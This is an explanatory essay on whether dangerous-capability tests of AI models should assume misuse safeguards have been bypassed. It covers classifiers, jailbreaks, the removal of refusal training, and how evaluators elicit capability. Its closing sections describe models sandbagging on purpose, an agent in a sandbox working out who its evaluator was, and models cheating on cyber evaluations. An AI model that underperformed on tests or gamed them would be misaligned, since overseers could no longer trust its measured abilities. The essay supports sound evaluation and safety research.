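# Whether dangerous capability tests should assume that misuse safeguards have been bypassed

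## Capability tests, safeguards and the two assumptions

A dangerous capability test measures how far an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. AI developers run these tests on their most capable models, usually before release, and so do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, to whom, and with what protections.

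Developers also add safeguards against misuse, including training the model to decline harmful requests, automatic filters, checks on who may hold an account, monitoring and bans. Attackers look for ways past these safeguards and sometimes succeed, so designers of dangerous capability tests have to decide how to treat them. They can switch the safeguards off and apply the result to the public product, on the assumption that a determined attacker will get past them anyway. Or they can take the safeguards into account at the strength testers have measured. This choice can determine whether the same model looks alarming or fairly safe.

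### What a capability test measures

Tests vary in cost and in the strength of the evidence they give. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an overview of practice from an industry body of AI developers, the lightest method is to compare a new model with an older one that the developer already judged safe enough to release. If the new model consistently scores lower, the assessment can usually stop there. A more demanding method tests whether the model can get a novice through a step that experts regard as a bottleneck, such as skilled laboratory work. In the most elaborate tests, novices work through a simulated attack sequence with and without the model, and evaluators compare how often they succeed. The difference is a measure of uplift, or how much more likely, cheaper or faster a harmful act becomes because the model is available.

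All of this depends on a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what harm they intend and what access they have. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno describes attackers as starting with some rungs of a ladder already in place, such as money, training, materials or a laboratory. A model may supply some of the missing rungs. A state weapons programme and a lone amateur can receive the same answer from a model but gain very different amounts from it.

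What counts as success also depends on the threat model, because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different steps. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. He compares this with a trial in which 153 participants had to do the laboratory work themselves, and AI access made no significant difference to how many completed the stages. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it did not test the stronger models that followed.

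Developers have to make specific assumptions about the attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could argue that its safeguards keep risk low. The attacker in this example is a novice with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic assumes a similar attacker, someone with a basic science background who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The company provisionally left shorter interactions out of its main analysis, but conceded that a novice might get a usable plan quickly and then carry it out without further help. This matters because several safeguards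 work best against an attacker who has to keep coming back.

### What a model can do and what a misuser can get

A capability test by itself measures a model's potential for harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, makes this part of its definition, under which realised harm also depends on where the developer deploys the model, what the user intends, and any filtering of the output. A model may have dangerous knowledge, yet almost none of it may appear in the output users receive.

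Refusals can make a model's dangerous capabilities hard to see. If a model declines most questions on a biology test, it gets a low score that looks like ignorance. The Frontier Model Forum's list of good practices therefore includes checking whether a low score reflects limited ability or a refusal to engage. To avoid this problem, evaluators use a helpful-only model, a version that answers nearly every request because the developer either never trained it to refuse or removed its refusals. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls this a "pre-mitigation model". Normal development may not produce such a version, in which case the developer has to make one for testing. A safeguards-off test, also called a pre-mitigation test, is a dangerous capability test on a helpful-only model with all filters disabled.

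Filtering hazardous material out of the training data lowers a model's score even in a test with safeguards off, because the model never acquires the knowledge. Evaluators therefore don't have to decide whether to give credit for filtering. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls this kind of measure capability limitation. The dispute is about measures that leave the knowledge in the model and try to control who can use it.

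### The layers a request passes through

Developers layer those measures because they expect each one to miss something. In an early outline of its system, Anthropic planned four layers, each designed to catch misuse that got past the one before.

Account checks are the first safeguard and happen before the user types anything. The developer can ask for proof of identity, as banks do, or admit only vetted organisations to a less restricted version. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer checks identity through a government login service, so a novice who loses an account has trouble opening another and may draw suspicion by trying. Vetting also lets a developer offer one model under different protections. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one underlying model offered as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and as Mythos 5, with fewer, for a small number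 of trusted partners in cyber defence. So a model may not have a single set of safeguards. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report on safeguards for each major deployment configuration instead of once per model.

Identity checks reveal little about intentions. A customer with a clean record can pass one and still plan misuse, and a thief can pass with a vetted customer's credentials, which is why Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for markets in leaked access keys. Checks can also be too crude. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

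Next, the request meets an input classifier. A classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. In the design that Clymer and colleagues describe, it logs a harmful request and rejects it before the main model sees it. This works well for plainly dangerous requests but badly for those that are innocent from one person and dangerous from another, which are very common in cybersecurity. Testing a network for weaknesses, for example, is ordinary professional work, but it is also how a break-in starts. As Anthropic explains in a post on Fable 5's classifiers, the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. The classifier usually cannot see that, so developers compensate by blocking more than they need to. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened this "safety margin" beyond that of any earlier launch, and accepted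 that more harmless requests would be blocked. Some misuse is also outside the classifiers' scope. Fable 5's cyber classifiers, for instance, are not meant to catch fraud without malware.

A request that gets through reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. This refusal training needs no separate filter for each subject, and it can take account of the whole conversation. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI ran jailbreak tests on the main model without the production safeguards, and cautioned that the results measure only one layer of several. The weakness of refusal training is that it leaves hazardous knowledge in the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports experiments on models with public weights, in which removing the safeguards made the models far more likely to answer hazardous questions and barely changed their accuracy.

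An output classifier then checks the answer. Because it looks at the request and the answer together, it can stop a harmful answer to a question that seemed harmless. But it has to run while the user waits, which limits how large and slow it can be. It is also poorly suited to noticing patterns that emerge only over weeks of use.

That is a job for the last layer, monitoring after the fact. Anthropic runs more powerful classifiers offline, where speed matters less, and with Fable 5 it began requiring 30-day retention of customer data to investigate jailbreaks. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. The developer also trains the model and the classifiers on newly discovered bypasses. Monitoring cannot recall an answer that someone has already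 read. This may not matter much against an attacker who needs dozens of answers over months, but it matters a great deal against one who needs a single good answer. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its protection was lower where a small amount of guidance would be enough.

How well the layers work varies widely between companies, and even between subjects within one company. In its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI found that some defences were hardened, while testers could get past others quickly and cheaply. GovAI notes that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and do not fully cover the rest, including access controls and monitoring after release.

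### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak, which some writers call a bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. OpenAI's system card defines jailbreaks by reference to refusal training, whereas Anthropic uses the term for getting past the safeguards as a whole. A classifier may still block a prompt that gets past refusal training.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks little beyond one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable method that unlocks nearly all the harmful help in a domain. Clymer and colleagues define a universal jailbreak strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy procedure that gets the same response that unrestricted access would. On that definition, an attacker with a universal jailbreak in effect has the helpful-only model. Anthropic's 2025 report treats universality as a matter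 of degree. The attacks of concern work on most questions in a domain and largely preserve the quality of the answers, but attacks can vary on both measures. Anthropic also stated that year that its strictest safeguards at the time were not intended to stop non-universal jailbreaks.

The distinction had practical consequences in June 2026, when the US government imposed its restrictions on Fable 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and classed the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government had evidently disagreed, though it lifted the controls on 30 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to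 Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak was no reason to recall such a widely used model. It added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that somebody probably would eventually.

### Closed deployment and released weights

Everything above assumes a closed deployment, in which the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves) and runs the model on its own computers. The developer can therefore inspect or block each request and change the filters at any time.

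Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately. The developer cannot check or ban accounts or read logs, and no classifier runs unless the user installs one. The released model keeps its refusal training, but users can remove it. The Safety Gap Toolkit measures effective dangerous capability, which is the share of hazardous questions a model answers multiplied by its accuracy on them. On hazardous biology, most of the models scored below 0.05 as released (Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which complied more readily, was an exception). Removing the safeguards raised the scores, and raised them more for larger models. For released weights, then, testing with safeguards off comes close to measuring what a misuser can get. Whether this also holds for closed deployments is more debatable.

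### The question and the two assumptions

Suppose a developer tests a closed model on 100 questions about hazardous biology. With safeguards off, the model answers all 100 and gets 80 right. With safeguards on, it answers 2 and refuses the rest. The toolkit's measure multiplies the share of questions answered by the accuracy of those answers, so the first result is 1.00 × 0.80 = 0.80. If accuracy stays the same with safeguards on, the second is 0.02 × 0.80 = 0.016, fifty times smaller. Which result describes the risk of releasing the model?

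Developers differ on whether to publish results with safeguards, without them, or both. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, which compared company practice in early 2025, OpenAI published both for its o1 model, Anthropic reported on "low-refusal" versions of its models but gave no matching results for the released versions, and Google's documentation for Gemini 1.5 covered only the model with safeguards.

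The figure of 0.80 measures what the model can do, while 0.016 measures what it gives to someone who asks plainly and accepts a refusal. A person planning an attack is unlikely to give up after a refusal, and what they would get depends on how much effort they put in. A separate safeguard test measures how much effort people need to get harmful help from the deployed model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* estimates risk from the capability test, the threat model and the safeguard test together.

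The conservative assumption is that attackers will get past the safeguards. Under this assumption, the test result with safeguards off represents the risk of the deployed model, so the developer in the example should decide whether to release it as though the public were getting the model that scored 0.80.

The credited-safeguards assumption is that safeguards reduce the deployed risk by as much as tests show they do. An evaluator who adopts it still starts from the 0.80, then lowers the estimate according to how hard a bypass is, how much of the model's ability it unlocks, and how quickly the developer shuts it down. The 0.016 alone does not justify a lower estimate, because it comes from people who did not try to bypass the safeguards.

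## The arguments for assuming a bypass and for crediting safeguards

People who say evaluators should "assume a bypass" can mean three things. The first is that evaluators should run the capability test with safeguards off. The second is that they should treat the result as the risk of the deployed system, which is the conservative assumption. The third is that a developer should plan for somebody to get past the safeguards at some unknown date. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others.

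### Three meanings of "assume a bypass"

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk from May 2025 to February 2026, gives the usual reason for testing with safeguards off. Jailbreaks and theft of the model's weights are possible, so testers should remove any safety mechanism that could obscure what the model can do. This argument doesn't assume that a bypass is easy or even likely, because the test measures what is at stake if one happens.

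If a test assumes that safeguards have been bypassed, treating its result as the risk of the deployed product means predicting that attackers will get nearly all of the model's help, without enough difficulty to deter them, and for long enough to use it. Any part of that prediction may be wrong for a particular product.

A developer plans for a bypass by setting up ways to notice a jailbreak, preparing to block it, and deciding in advance when it would restrict access. Anthropic's safeguard plans, published in October 2024, also covered jailbreaks that it could not patch immediately. It would adjust the model's prompting to reinforce the safety limits in the meantime, and pass cases that needed judgement to human reviewers.

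Someone can test with safeguards off and plan for a bypass without predicting that one will happen. Anthropic took this position in Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If the company could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold with safeguards off, it also had to test the deployed system. It had to show that attackers with realistic access and resources were "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently, and that it would fix any compromise promptly. Anthropic therefore credited safeguards only after testing them. It doubted that a model could pass if the company released the weights or let untrusted customers fine-tune the model (train it further) without moderation, because the safeguards would then be easy to remove.

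Clymer and colleagues combine the claims in the same way. They estimate the risk of the helpful-only model, lower that estimate according to how much effort testers needed to get past the safeguards, and then simulate every safeguard suddenly failing to see whether the developer could react in time.

Assuming a bypass makes a difference only for models with dangerous abilities. If testers turn the safeguards off, try hard enough to draw out such abilities, and find none, a bypass gives an attacker nothing dangerous, and the strength of the safeguards hardly matters for that release. The arguments below concern models that do have dangerous abilities.

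### Why assume that attackers will get through

Far more people try to bypass a public model than a developer can hire to test it. Suppose a developer pays 50 testers to work 40 hours each, a total of 2,000 hours, and after release 10,000 users spend five hours each trying to bypass the safeguards, a total of 50,000 hours. Suppose also that finding a universal jailbreak takes 10,000 hours of searching on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. The testers then have about an 18% chance of finding it before release, and the public has a better than 99% chance of finding it afterwards. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show how careful testers can fail to find a jailbreak that the public finds soon after release. Clymer and colleagues, who favour crediting safeguards, accept that many more people look for jailbreaks after release and that the safeguards may weaken as a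 result.

A tester can achieve more in an hour than a hobbyist can, though. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer hires people for their skill at evading safeguards and pays them for success. It lets them attempt harmful requests in whatever order is easiest, and if they are banned, it adds time to their score instead of locking them out. Testing also continues after release, with a bounty programme that pays members of the public for finding jailbreaks. It is still uncertain how far these advantages make up for having fewer testers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists as a goal that the company's own testers should become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programme together.

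Also, the person who misuses a jailbreak may not be the one who found it. A hobbyist may work on one for months out of curiosity and post it online, where a novice with little skill can copy it in minutes. This is a serious problem for any estimate based on how long one tester, working alone, takes to bypass the safeguards.

But the developer can read the same post. Clymer and colleagues have their testers search the internet and black markets as a misuser would, and the developer buys any jailbreak a novice could afford. The most widely shared jailbreaks should therefore stop working soonest. This is less reassuring about a small group that trades a method privately, and it doesn't help if an attacker gets everything they need before the developer acts.

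Another argument for assuming a bypass is that safeguards can change while the capability stays. The capability is in the model's weights, but a classifier protects the public only while the developer keeps it running and well tuned. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog on companies' safety practices, wrote that some companies' protections looked adequate but that it was unclear whether the companies applied them all the time. He also quoted passages from the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that left room for weaker protections if competitors did not adopt comparable ones. OpenAI attached conditions, including that its safeguards would remain more protective than the competitor's.

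A developer can also strengthen its safeguards or restrict access after release. Scores from tests with safeguards off can rise over time, because better prompting and tools improve the same model's performance. For this reason, Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new assessment once six months' worth of such improvements had accumulated. A launch-day score may therefore underestimate the risk a year later, even if the test assumed that safeguards had been bypassed. In Version 3.4, Anthropic commits to keeping its safeguards consistent with what it has published or reporting noteworthy departures. This makes it easier for outsiders to notice if the safeguards weaken, but they depend on the company to report it.

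The remaining argument is that the two possible mistakes are not equally harmful. If an evaluator credits safeguards that then fail, many people could die. If an evaluator ignores safeguards that would have held, the developer loses sales and the public goes without a useful product. Suppose the first mistake does 1,000 units of harm and the second does 10, and let *p* be the probability that safeguards fail with disastrous results. The expected harm from releasing the model is 1,000*p*, and the expected harm from withholding it is 10(1 − *p*). Releasing is better only if *p* is below 10/1,010, or about 1%.

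The unequal harms therefore justify a very demanding standard of proof, but an evaluator still needs the safeguard tests to judge whether *p* is nearer 20% or 0.1%. The calculation also depends on the harm from withholding the model, which may be much greater than 10 if the model helps people find and fix security flaws or do medical research.

### Why credit the safeguards

A test with safeguards off measures what people could do if the model answered every request immediately. Most misusers of a closed model would get much less. Clymer and colleagues point out that jailbreaking may take more time than the answers save. If a novice needs 300 hours to get past the safeguards, and the model's help would replace 100 hours of reading, the novice would be better off reading. The model could therefore have impressive results with safeguards off and still give this person no uplift once deployed.

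However, what most misusers get may not matter much, because a single attacker can cause a catastrophe. If 999 people give up and one gets through, the average effort is a poor measure of the risk. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring testers who are more competent on average than the novices they represent. But their argument covers only novices, and a well-funded team would require different testers and different numbers. In Version 3.4, Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the whole industry when models could substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Under that standard, even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

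Crediting safeguards also gives developers a reason to improve them. If one company's safeguards hold for ten hours and another's for a thousand, both deployments have the same risk under the conservative assumption, so the second company's extra work doesn't improve its assessment. A defender of the assumption might reply that safeguards can be left out of the capability score and rewarded at a different stage. Under Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, the capability test determined which protections a model needed, and a separate assessment determined whether the company had them. But this approach credits safeguards in the release decision, so it gives up the conservative assumption where it would matter most.

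Crediting safeguards also gives a developer a reason to test gently, since a weak attack makes a safeguard look strong. Clymer and colleagues try to remove this temptation with rules for testing. Testers own no shares in the company and earn more when they succeed. The developer can train its safeguards on the testers' attempts only through the same patching it would use for the public, because otherwise the safeguards might become good at stopping only the testers. Outsiders still have to trust that the company has followed these rules.

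Finally, the conservative assumption can block useful releases. By August 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all stated that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. On a strict reading of the conservative assumption, the advice would have been not to offer any of these models to the public, however good the safeguards were. Clymer and colleagues warn that very conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. Their warning is about caution within their own estimate, which gives safeguards some credit, so it applies more strongly to an estimate that gives them none.

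This objection assumes that the alarms are false. If attackers can get past a company's safeguards in an afternoon, an evaluator is right to raise the alarm about every capable model the company makes. A developer also has options other than full release or no release, such as offering the model only to vetted customers or blocking a whole dangerous subject.

Some people who worry a great deal about AI still give this risk a low priority. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman describes misuse of closed models as a small problem compared with the theft of weights and AI systems with goals of their own. In his view, a developer only has to avoid adding to what misusers can already get elsewhere, such as from models with public weights or weak safeguards, and companies largely know how to do that. He also expects everyone to notice that misuse is serious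 before it becomes catastrophic, and companies could then stop deploying models widely. His argument is weakest here because it relies on a warning. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving harms as an open question because a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards in time. They also find it hard to make their argument when a few requests could lead to significant harm.

### The proposal to report both tests

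In March 2025, Dillon Bowen, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski, Adam Gleave and Chris Cundy of FAR.AI argued for a way around part of this dispute in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. They describe the two tests as bounds that should be read together. The test with safeguards off approximates the worst case, though imperfectly, because evaluators may not draw out everything the model can do. The test of the deployed model gives only a lower bound on the harm, because testers cannot find every jailbreak.

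| With safeguards off | As deployed | What the researchers conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Refuses dangerous requests | Probably safe, even with public weights |
| No dangerous capability | Often complies | May be safe now, but needs better safeguards before a more capable model |
| Dangerous capability | Refuses dangerous requests | May be safe as a closed deployment, with restrictions and well-protected weights |
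| Dangerous capability | Often complies | Needs stronger safeguards before any deployment |

They allow closed deployment of a capable model that refuses dangerous requests, so they do not assume a bypass when making that decision. They use the worst case for other purposes, such as deciding how heavily to guard the weights.

Their survey found that few companies published enough to place a model in the table. Among companies other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose reports are described above, Meta summed up its chemical and biological tests of Llama 3.1 in one sentence, without making clear whether the model it tested had safeguards. In its cybersecurity tests, Meta described some models as "without guardrails", but they still refused requests. Alibaba published a brief check of how often its Qwen-2 model complied with harmful requests, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation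 of its V3 model. Outside evaluators, including the UK's institute, had mostly tested released versions, perhaps because companies did not give them other versions.

To show why both results matter, the FAR.AI researchers compared four commercial models. They had no helpful-only versions, so they estimated each model's knowledge from about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that the released models almost never refused. They then used GPT-4o to turn the questions into open-ended requests, kept the 39 that an automatic filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10–15%, a difference that a capability test alone would not have shown.

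| Model | Correct on chemistry questions | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | about 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The conclusions depend heavily on the score an evaluator treats as dangerous. If that score is 60% on the knowledge questions, o1 may be suitable for a closed deployment and GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards first. If it is 80%, none of the four models counts as dangerous. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a restatement published that July, the same researchers called their thresholds arbitrary and the exercise a proof of concept.

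A bigger limitation for anyone deciding how much credit to give safeguards is that the dangerous requests in this experiment were plain ones, and nobody tried to get past a refusal. The researchers recognise this and recommend that companies test how easily people can circumvent the safeguards as well as how often the model refuses.

They also answer the objection that a developer needs only one sound argument for safety. On that view, a company can stop testing once it has shown either that its model can't cause serious harm or that its safeguards are reliable. They reply that the other result would still help the company plan for a more capable successor or for a failure of its safeguards. The objection seems right for the immediate release of an incapable model, but it's much weaker for a capable one, since a developer that doesn't know what its model could do without safeguards can't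 judge how reliable they need to be.

### What has changed since March 2025

Two months later, companies began to change their claims. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, developers had previously maintained that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic stopped making this claim with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, followed by OpenAI with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI with Grok 4 in August. Each now relied on safeguards to argue that its strongest model was safe to offer, at least with respect to biological weapons, so how much credit safeguards deserve became a practical question.

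The companies' published evidence varied greatly. Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, though not a complete argument for safety. Google DeepMind disclosed almost nothing about how its safeguards worked or how strong they were. xAI reported that Grok 4, even without its filters, answered none of the harmful requests by default and 1% with a jailbreak. Stein-Perlman doubted this because the model answered direct requests about a nerve agent, though he allowed that xAI might have deliberately left that subject outside its safeguards.

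Anthropic has since moved closer to what the FAR.AI researchers wanted. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover what its models can do and how well the safeguards work, then assess the risk that remains "after accounting for our mitigations", which means crediting the safeguards. However, Anthropic may redact parts of the reports, and the policy requires outside review only in some circumstances. The AI Security Institute, several of whose researchers wrote the safety case with Clymer, also supports crediting safeguards.

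None of these organisations fully applies the conservative assumption to a closed deployment. The US government came closest in practice with its June 2026 restrictions on Fable 5, though it may have had other reasons for them.

### The facts that decide between the views

The two sides agree on much of the reasoning but expect different things of particular products. The difference shows in Anthropic's recommendation for the industry, which in Version 3.4 asks developers for a strong case that their safeguards are difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". Whether such a case holds depends on the resources a bypass requires, how much an attacker gains from it and how long developers take to patch it.

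Bypassing safeguards takes time, money and skill. If a novice can copy a working jailbreak from a forum, it takes almost none of these, and the test result with safeguards off is a fair description of the capability available to the novice. How much of the helpful-only model's ability an attacker gets depends on how narrow the jailbreak is and how much it degrades the answers. The attacker can keep using the method only until the developer patches it.

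How much each of these matters depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes two weeks to find, gives answers as good as the helpful-only model's, and lasts three days before the developer blocks it. An attacker who needs 60 answers over three months, each depending on laboratory work done since the last, would have to find new jailbreaks repeatedly, so the safeguards deserve substantial credit. An attacker who needs only two answers could get both on the first day the jailbreak works, so the safeguards would delay them by only about two weeks.

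## Running the capability test with safeguards off

Both assumptions start from the model's score with safeguards off. To get that score, evaluators obtain a version of the model that doesn't refuse, switch off the classifiers around it, and check that refusals have almost disappeared. They then give the model the tools and effort the assumed attacker would have, and record any protection that stayed on. Most mistakes in this process make the model look less capable than it is, so the test could miss a dangerous capability.

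### Getting a version that does not refuse

Only the developer of a closed model can switch off its safeguards, and some are easier to remove than others. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists classifiers and offline detection among the protections on GPT-6 Astra. These are separate systems that the company can disconnect for a test. Refusals come from the model's weights, so testing without them requires a different version of the model.

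One option is to test a version of the model that never learned to refuse. A language model first learns to predict text, which produces a "base model", and only later learns to follow instructions and decline harmful ones. A base model rarely refuses, but it also isn't trained to answer questions, and may respond to one by writing more questions. A low score may therefore only mean that the testers prompted it badly. In its first set of rules for catastrophic risks, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to write prompts tailored to the base model for this reason.

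A developer can also repeat the later stages of training without the refusal examples. The resulting helpful-only model is a capable assistant, but two training runs don't give identical models, and it can fall behind the product. If the developer makes it in March and keeps improving the product's programming skills until a June release, the helpful-only model's cyber score won't reflect those improvements.

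Removing refusals from the finished model avoids that problem because testers begin with every skill the public version has, but the removal may damage some of those skills. FAR.AI's researchers measured this damage in 2025 for *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, using five of Meta's Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). They removed refusals from some copies with a short round of further training and from others by editing the weights directly. Each model then took a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, responded to 283 openly dangerous requests, and answered 100 harmless trivia questions. Another AI model graded the quality of the trivia answers.

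Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while altered copies complied with as many as 95%. Knowledge scores, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, hardly changed. But further training typically lowered the quality of the trivia answers by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The direct edit left quality almost unchanged. A developer that made its helpful-only model by further training and checked it only with multiple-choice questions would miss this loss, which could matter a great deal in a test that asks for a long, coherent plan.

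The researchers lacked the hardware to apply the direct edit to the 405-billion-parameter model, so their evidence that it does little damage covers only models with up to 70 billion parameters. They studied only one other family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and both families are far weaker than the models that developers now test. Their measure may also overstate the danger, because it combines willingness to answer dangerous questions with accuracy on harmless ones, and a model may be less accurate on the dangerous ones.

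Still, the experiments show that testing with safeguards on can hide large differences in capability. Suppose the smallest and largest models both comply with 5% of dangerous requests. Multiplying the compliance rate by accuracy gives 0.05 × 0.55 ≈ 0.03 for the smallest and 0.05 × 0.85 ≈ 0.04 for the largest, which look almost the same. If both comply with 95%, the results are 0.52 and 0.81. The actual scores followed this pattern.

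Further training can also push a score too high if the training examples add knowledge of biology as well as reduce refusals. The helpful-only version then contains knowledge that the released model lacks, so its score would overstate the risk of a closed model that customers cannot train themselves. Developers can reduce the problem by drawing the examples from subjects that the test does not cover.

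Testers can check whether either version has lost ability by giving both the same harmless tasks from the same field, such as planning an ordinary laboratory experiment. If the public model scores 70% and the helpful-only model 62%, removing the safeguards has probably made the model less capable, and its score on the dangerous tasks is probably too low as well.

### Checking that refusals are negligible

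The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing a variant of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals". It gives no number, but arithmetic shows why the rate has to be very low.

Suppose a test has 200 questions, and the model refuses 30 and gets 102 of the other 170 right. If the evaluator counts refusals as wrong answers, the score is 102/200, or 51%. If the model could have answered all 30 correctly, the score should be 132/200, or 66%. A company that treats 55% as the danger line can't tell which side of it the model is on. Leaving out the refused questions gives 102/170, or 60%, but this isn't a fair estimate either, because the model probably refused the most dangerous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest. With 2 refusals instead of 30, the uncertainty would be only one percentage point.

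A refusal rate that seems negligible on single questions can ruin a test that takes many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, that takes 32 steps. Suppose a model refuses at 2% of steps, at random, and a refusal ends the attempt. It will get through all 32 steps without refusing only 0.98³² = 52% of the time, so nearly half of its attempts will fail for reasons unrelated to skill. The loss may be smaller in practice, because a real agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) may try again after refusing.

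Evaluators can get around refusals on multiple-choice tests. The FAR.AI researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D as its first word and took the highest as its choice, so they got an answer even from a model that was about to refuse. This method requires access to the probabilities, and it doesn't work for open-ended tasks.

Some refusals are harder to count because the model agrees to help and then gives a vague answer or leaves out the important step. Evaluators have to read the transcripts to find these cases, which is slow when an agent has run for many hours. In October 2026 AISI released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

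### Tools, budget and effort

Once the model answers freely, testers have to get it to perform as well as it can, a process researchers call elicitation. This includes building a scaffold, software that lets the model run commands, keep notes and retry after mistakes. A model that fails a hacking task in a chat window may succeed when it can run its own programs and read the errors.

The token budget matters as much. When AISI ran The Last Ones with budgets of up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), models got further as the budget rose. In a 2026 post, *More compute, more capability*, AISI reported that raising the usual caps changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving. A test that stops too early therefore understates what the model can do.

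Evaluators therefore have to decide how much the assumed attacker could spend. If one attempt costs $170 and the attacker has $30,000, the limit that Clymer and colleagues set for their novice, the attacker can make about 176 attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an evaluator who runs 12 has an 89% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who runs all 176 has about an 83% chance of at least one. The attacker also needs to recognise the success, which is easy when breaking into a computer and much harder with a laboratory procedure that nobody has tried yet.

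For these reasons, and because scaffolds and prompts keep improving, OpenAI treats any one-time result as a lower bound on what people could get from the model. A model that fails a task in one test might still be able to do it under other conditions.

This reasoning assumes that the successes are real, and some are not. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in the test environment scores without having the skill. So a score is a lower bound only after evaluators have checked how the model earned it. Even then, it is a lower bound on ability at the test's tasks, which may be easier than a real attack.

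### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Removing refusals doesn't solve this. Sandbagging is harder to detect than refusals because a deliberate wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

To sandbag in tests and perform well elsewhere, a model has to notice that it is in a test, and some models can. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and asking what it could learn there. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. This doesn't show that the agent would have used what it learned to hide its abilities.

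One way to catch sandbagging is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but this may become less reliable. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI stressed the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. AISI has tried other approaches. In 2025 it evaluated ten detection methods in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models that may be hiding abilities and another team tries to identify which ones are.

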